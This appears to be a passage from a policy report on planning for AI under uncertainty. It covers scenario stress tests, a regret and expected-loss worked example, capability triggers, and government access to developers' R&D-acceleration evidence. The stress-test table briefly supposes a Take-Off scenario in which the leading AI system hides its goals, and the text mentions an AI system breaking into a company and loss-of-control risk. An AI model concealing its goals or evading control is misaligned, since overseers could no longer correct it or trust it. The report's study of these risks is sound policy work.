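If the writers also issued an update every four months, and each took two months to prepare, the evidence would never be more than six months old. The factor would then be between 1.8 and 2.8. Updates wouldn't speed up the underlying research, though. Bengio pointed out at the UN launch that studies of AI's effect on jobs take one or two years, so even a new report may describe the effects of old systems.

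The easiest way to update a report is for the chair to add a note. Work on the January 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced striking test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio, the chair, added a page about them before publication. The two updates of late 2025 also covered new developments, but more thoroughly.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issues "thematic briefs" between its annual reports. It published the first, on the Hugging Face incident, on 21 September 2026, about two months after OpenAI's disclosure. To publish that quickly, the panel released the brief as an advance unedited version. Governments would otherwise have had a long wait for the next annual report, which will inform a meeting in May 2027. The panel also plans briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments.

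Quick updates can introduce bias. A panel would write an urgent brief when an AI system breaks into a company, but not when a diagnostic tool works well for another year. Governments that read only the briefs would therefore hear mostly about failures. The panel can reduce this bias by publishing updates on fixed dates, with the same measures of benefit and harm each time, and adding special briefs when something important happens.

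Older editions also need updating, because people still quote them. The February 2026 report still contains the statement that current systems lack the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control. An official who downloads it in December cannot tell that the "current" systems are those of the previous year. It would take a few minutes to add a dated note beside the statement, with a link to the September brief.

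## Using scenarios to choose a policy

Ministers have to act before scientists agree on what AI will do. Many governments rank dangers by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top of the list. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, call this approach "predict-then-act" and give a British example of its failure. Pandemic influenza topped the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, as COVID-19 was.

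A government can instead start from its options and ask how each would do in several different futures. It then looks for a robust policy, meaning one that performs acceptably in many of those futures even if it is the best in none.

### Backcasting, stress testing and shock testing

The Government Office for Science recommends three exercises to departments that use its five scenarios.

In backcasting, officials choose the future they want and work backwards to the present. Suppose they want the health service to be able, by 2030, to replace any AI supplier within a month. It would have to rehearse a switch in 2029, sign contracts that allow one in 2028 and change its purchasing rules in 2027. Officials then mark which steps Britain controls and which depend on others. Backcasting counters the habit of planning only from present circumstances, but it can't settle which future is desirable.

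In stress testing, also called wind-tunnelling, officials assess how one policy would perform in each scenario. Suppose Britain is considering a rule requiring its AI Security Institute to test the most capable models before release. The results might look like this.

| Scenario | How the rule might perform |
|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Adequately, though there is less danger to catch |
| Open Frontier | Poorly, because developers abroad publish powerful models that anyone can download |
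| Augmented Growth | Well, because allies share safety standards |
| Transformation Economy | Adequately on safety, but the main harm is unemployment, which a safety test does not prevent |
| Take-Off | Poorly, because Britain gets access months after the United States does, and the leading system hides its goals |

In both scenarios where the rule does poorly, Britain depends on decisions made abroad. Officials could therefore seek early access to foreign models without knowing which scenario will occur. The office wants them to look for measures like this that recur across scenarios, and to separate those they can take now from those that require influence over others.

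In shock testing, officials consider what would happen if an assumption behind the plan failed. The office distinguishes policies expected to work, trends expected to continue and unexpected events. Its examples are safety checks that fail because nobody can test a general system on every use, a newcomer that the big technology companies can't catch up with, and worldwide support for common safety standards. The list should include welcome surprises because they can also make a plan obsolete. For each shock, officials ask whether it would make some scenarios more likely and what they should prepare in advance.

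These exercises depend on the honesty of the people who run them. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC, 2019) warns of confirmation bias in wind-tunnelling, since a team that likes its policy can usually find a reason it would survive. Asking people from another department to look for ways the policy could fail would reduce this problem.

### Robust decision making

A stress test does not show a minister which option to choose when each is best in a different future. Robust decision making, a method from RAND, combines scenarios with computer models to compare the options more systematically. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, stresses that the aim is to improve decisions rather than predictions.

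1. The people affected by the decision list the options, their goals and the things they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run each option through a model hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time.
3. They look for what the bad results have in common. For example, a retraining plan might fail mainly when jobs disappear within two years and colleges need three years to expand.
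4. They change the plan to remove the weakness, show what the change would cost, and test it again.

Departments that use the British scenarios receive them ready-made and then test their plans against them. In robust decision making, the most useful scenarios come from the test itself and describe the conditions in which a particular plan fails. This keeps the discussion close to the decision, but it requires somebody to build a model. According to Lempert, RAND uses the method for water supply, energy and coastal protection. Analysts in those fields can model rivers, power grids and shorelines, but nobody has a comparable model of how a society will respond to AI.

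Hallegatte, Shah and colleagues interviewed World Bank project leaders for *Investment Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* and concluded that no single method is best in general. The choice depends on a project's lifetime, cost and vulnerability. For many decisions about AI, a small table of options and scenarios is a reasonable start.

### A worked example

Suppose a government can wait, introduce staged controls (light rules now, with stricter ones later if they prove necessary) or impose strict controls now. The table gives invented losses for each option, which include the harm from AI, the cost of the controls and any benefits the controls prevent. The number in brackets is the regret, which is the option's loss minus the smallest loss of any option in the same scenario. Under take-off, for example, the loss is 100 from waiting and 20 from strict controls, so the regret of waiting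 is 80.

| Option | Slow progress | Continued progress | Take-off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 (0) | 30 (15) | 100 (80) | 80 |
| Staged controls | 10 (10) | 15 (0) | 50 (30) | 30 |
| Strict controls now | 40 (40) | 25 (10) | 20 (0) | 40 |

A cautious government might choose the option whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest, which is staged controls, at 30. It can make this choice without estimating how likely each scenario is.

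A government willing to use probabilities can calculate the expected loss by multiplying each loss by the probability of its scenario and adding the results. The next table shows this calculation for three advisers with different views.

| Probability of slow, continued and take-off progress | Waiting | Staged controls | Strict controls now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85%, 13%, 2% | **5.9** | 11.5 | 37.7 |
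| 50%, 40%, 10% | 22 | **16** | 32 |
| 20%, 30%, 50% | 59 | 31.5 | **25.5** |

Each adviser favours a different policy, although all three accept the same table of losses. The minister now needs to know how far their probabilities would have to change before their advice did. Suppose everyone agrees that continued progress has a 30% chance, and let t be the chance of take-off. Slow progress then has a chance of 0.7 − t, and the expected losses are:

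waiting: 0.3 × 30 + 100t = 9 + 100t

staged controls: 10 × (0.7 − t) + 0.3 × 15 + 50t = 11.5 + 40t

strict controls: 40 × (0.7 − t) + 0.3 × 25 + 20t = 35.5 − 20t.

Staged controls are the best choice when t, the chance of take-off, is between about 4% and 40%. Waiting is better below that range, and strict controls are better above it. Two experts who put the chance at 10% and 35% therefore don't need to resolve their disagreement for this decision. The smaller difference between estimates of 2% and 6% matters more, because the government should wait if the chance is 2% and introduce staged controls if it is 6%.

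The probabilities of the other scenarios can matter as much as the probability of take-off. If the chance of continued progress is above 40%, waiting is never the best option, even if take-off is impossible. Officials who focus only on the probability of take-off may not ask whether the chance of continued progress is above 40%, which is easier to answer and could rule out waiting.

### Which options and scenarios are on the list

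An official could change the regret rule's recommendation by adding an option that has no chance of adoption. Suppose someone adds a complete ban on advanced AI, with losses of 90, 80 and 5. The ban's largest regret is 90, so the rule would not choose it. But its loss under take-off is lower than that of strict controls, so the regret of staged controls in that scenario rises from 30 to 45. The largest regret of strict controls is still 40, so the rule now recommends them instead of staged controls.

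A third option can change how two policies compare on regret, but not how they compare on expected loss. Analysts can best answer this objection by publishing both calculations and repeating the regret calculation without any option that the government would never choose. They should tell the minister if this changes which policy ranks first.

The result also depends on which scenarios the government includes. If it leaves out slow progress, the largest regret is 30 for staged controls and only 10 for strict ones, so strict controls again rank first. Mengesha and colleagues report that 12 of the 15 planning scenarios of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities the agency derived from them. They recommend declaring a few dimensions in advance, such as whether a harm is intended, and including a scenario for every combination. Choosing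 the dimensions still requires judgement, but declaring them lets outsiders see the choice.

### The health department's three scenarios

The Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) adapted the British scenarios to examine its own strategies, and the Government Office for Science published the work as a case study. DHSC assumed high AI capability because it saw the strategic question for health and care as how the British system would use, govern and benefit from advanced AI. It dropped Slow Burn and Open Frontier, kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended those three further into the future.

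This made the questions much more specific. The question of "access" became whether the health service had the infrastructure to use AI widely, and "global cooperation" became partly a question of whether Britain should build its AI or buy it. DHSC then examined how each scenario would affect patients, staff, equity and the health and social care systems, and asked clinicians, regulators and people from the AI sector whether the scenarios were credible. The result is more useful to a hospital manager than a general account of the world in 2030. The assumption about capability also looks sensible, given how quickly events overtook the slow scenarios.

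But when DHSC dropped Open Frontier and its weak AI, it also lost the scenario with the widest access to powerful models. A department deciding whether to build or buy, and how to avoid depending on one supplier, should surely consider a future with plenty of good free models. Open Frontier also has widespread cyberattacks, which matter to hospitals. DHSC could have raised the AI capability in that scenario and kept the rest.

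Dropping Slow Burn is easier to defend, but it also has a drawback. A health service that trained fewer radiologists because it expected excellent AI would be short of both radiologists and usable AI if the AI performed worse than expected or took a long time to be approved. Planners using only the three remaining scenarios would miss this risk, because all three assume high adoption as well as high capability.

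### Values and choices that nobody can undo

A table of losses can hide a political choice, because science cannot determine how many lost jobs or delayed medicines equal a given risk of disaster. In the worked example, whoever chose the losses judged a take-off without controls to be 2.5 times as bad as strict controls that turn out to be unnecessary (100 against 40). If the government thought all the losses under take-off were more than a third higher than the table shows, the regret of staged controls would exceed 40 and strict controls would become the preferred policy.

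The usual reply is that an explicit number is better than a hidden one because people can argue with it. Analysts can also report deaths, incomes and civil liberties in separate tables. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes robust decision making as a method for handling several objectives as well as several scenarios. Keeping the objectives separate makes the conflicts between them visible, but ministers still have to resolve those conflicts.

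Choosing a decision rule is a value judgement. Minimising the largest regret gives a one-in-a-million scenario the same influence as a likely one, which few people would accept in every case. Mengesha and colleagues therefore applied several rules to the same ratings of capabilities that governments might need in an AI crisis. One rule counted any capability that helps without backfiring, and another counted only protection against the worst cases. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. When the researchers counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis outright, mobilising institutions helped in 4% of scenarios, while the figure for containing AI systems already in use rose to 32%.

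If most rules lead to the same choice, a government can act before deciding how cautious to be. But the researchers assigned the ratings themselves and covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, so the ranking is just an illustration.

Irreversible choices are harder to fit into any of these methods. Nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have copied it, and a country whose laws drive AI companies abroad may not get them back by repealing those laws. Regret treats such losses like any others. A government can partly correct for this by counting the loss of future options as a harm, which favours policies that it can tighten or relax later. It can also set a limit that no option may exceed. In the example, a limit of 60 would rule out waiting, and a limit of 45 would leave only strict controls. This doesn't help when every option closes off something important, which waiting can also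 do.

### Adaptive plans and triggers

Staged controls are attractive mainly because the government can change them. An adaptive plan sets out what to do now, which measurements to watch (the signposts), which values will lead to action (the triggers) and what that action will be.

Suppose parliament passes the strict rules now but suspends them until a trigger is met, and that this reduces the loss under take-off from 50 to 30. The regrets of the staged option are then 10, 0 and 10. If continued progress has a 30% chance, strict controls now would be the better choice only if the chance of take-off were above 60%, compared with 40% without the trigger. This makes it easier for people who disagree about the probability of take-off to agree on a policy. However, a false alarm would raise the loss under continued progress from 15 to 25, because the strict controls would take effect.

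A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. Imagine that strict controls have to be in force before AI can complete software tasks that take a person 160 hours, or about a month of work. The government needs two months to confirm a measurement, four to decide and six to put the controls into effect, which makes twelve months. If the length of task doubles every four months, it will double three times while the government responds, so the trigger has to be

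160 / 2³ = 20 hours.

If it doubles every two months, it will double six times, and the trigger has to be

160 / 2⁶ = 2.5 hours,

which the best systems had already reached in 2025. A government that prepared its powers in advance and needed only four months could wait until 80 hours in the slower case and 40 in the faster one. Shortening the response is often easier than improving the forecast.

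A plan should also name a second signpost in case measurements of the main one stop working. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI needs for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

### Who holds the measurements

In the two middle British scenarios, AI automates much of AI research but the returns diminish, while in Take-Off, automated research sets off rapid self-improvement. To tell which is happening, a government needs to find out how much AI is speeding up research at the leading companies, and whether anything is slowing that process down.

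METR, which measures the length of software tasks, examined this at Anthropic for about 11 weeks between August and October 2026, using internal data and staff interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI itself probably accounted for most of the acceleration. It also found no major bottleneck to further acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. The evidence therefore points towards Take-Off but does not show that it has begun.

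Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that it had done so. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, which makes a second opinion more valuable. Mowshowitz points out that the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks. A government would need that analysis most to tell continued progress from take-off.

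Public data are a poor substitute for developers' internal data. Mowshowitz argues that the results of released models could be explained by a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, and that the lasting acceleration appears only when unreleased models are included. Even with internal data, whether a policy trigger is met can depend on the measure chosen. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. A trigger that required staff to be ten times as productive would have been met, but one that required benchmark scores to rise three times as fast would not.

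Companies also judge whether their own triggers have been met. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for risks from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the threshold had already been crossed. It also concluded that the public version of the company's August report understated the acceleration. A government should decide in advance whose judgement counts if the evaluator and the company disagree about whether a threshold has been reached.

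Members of the British parliament asked Anthropic for the full assessment. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White said that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers to speed up, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. The concern about rivals is serious, because publishing ways to make faster progress could increase the danger that the assessment was meant to measure. But that concern does not apply to showing the evidence to a few people in confidence. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee that made the request, made the same point in a reply that day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

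The committee had no easy way to insist. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee's report on AI safety lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of statutory powers to access models and the lack of independent checks on developers' safety claims. The report proposes a regulator that could require such checks and pause dangerous training. An adaptive plan for AI needs powers like these, or an agreement that serves the same purpose, because a trigger is of little use to a government that can't see the measurement it depends on.

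Timing is also a problem. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read out parts of a letter from the AI Security Institute to a committee of MPs. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he also announced a new Cabinet committee on AI. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that his main international goal is an agreement at a summit in November 2027. At the pace METR estimated, the company would by then have made about two more years of progress by the earlier standard. By contrast, Anthropic announced on the day Burnham spoke that it would delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen safety. Companies can respond within weeks, so a plan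 for a fast-moving danger should include commitments from them as well as new laws.

### Whether scenario work changes decisions

The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used its 2023 scenarios to stress-test policies, but a department can do this without changing its policies. The Department of Health and Social Care case study describes how the department chose, extended and checked its scenarios, but does not mention any policy that changed as a result.

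When the Government Office for Science released a new edition of its handbook on such methods, James Ancell, head of futures and foresight at Britain's Joint Data and Analysis Centre, said that the final step to action is "too often missed, or rushed". This is one practitioner's impression, but he was welcoming the handbook and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Mengesha and colleagues similarly criticise the 2026 scenarios for not setting out what a government would have to be able to do in the possible worlds they explore.

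The failure of Britain's influenza plan in 2020 is evidence that relying on one expected future can go wrong. It is weaker evidence that a set of scenarios would have worked, because planners might have written five scenarios and still left out infection without symptoms.

Departments could cheaply collect better evidence on whether scenarios change decisions. Before a stress test, officials would write down which option they preferred, how much they would spend on it and what would change their minds. They would answer the same questions afterwards and again a year later, when somebody could check what the department had done. If several teams faced similar decisions, half of them, chosen at random, could use the scenarios first while the others planned as usual. Even then, a changed decision might not be a better one, and it could take years to find out.
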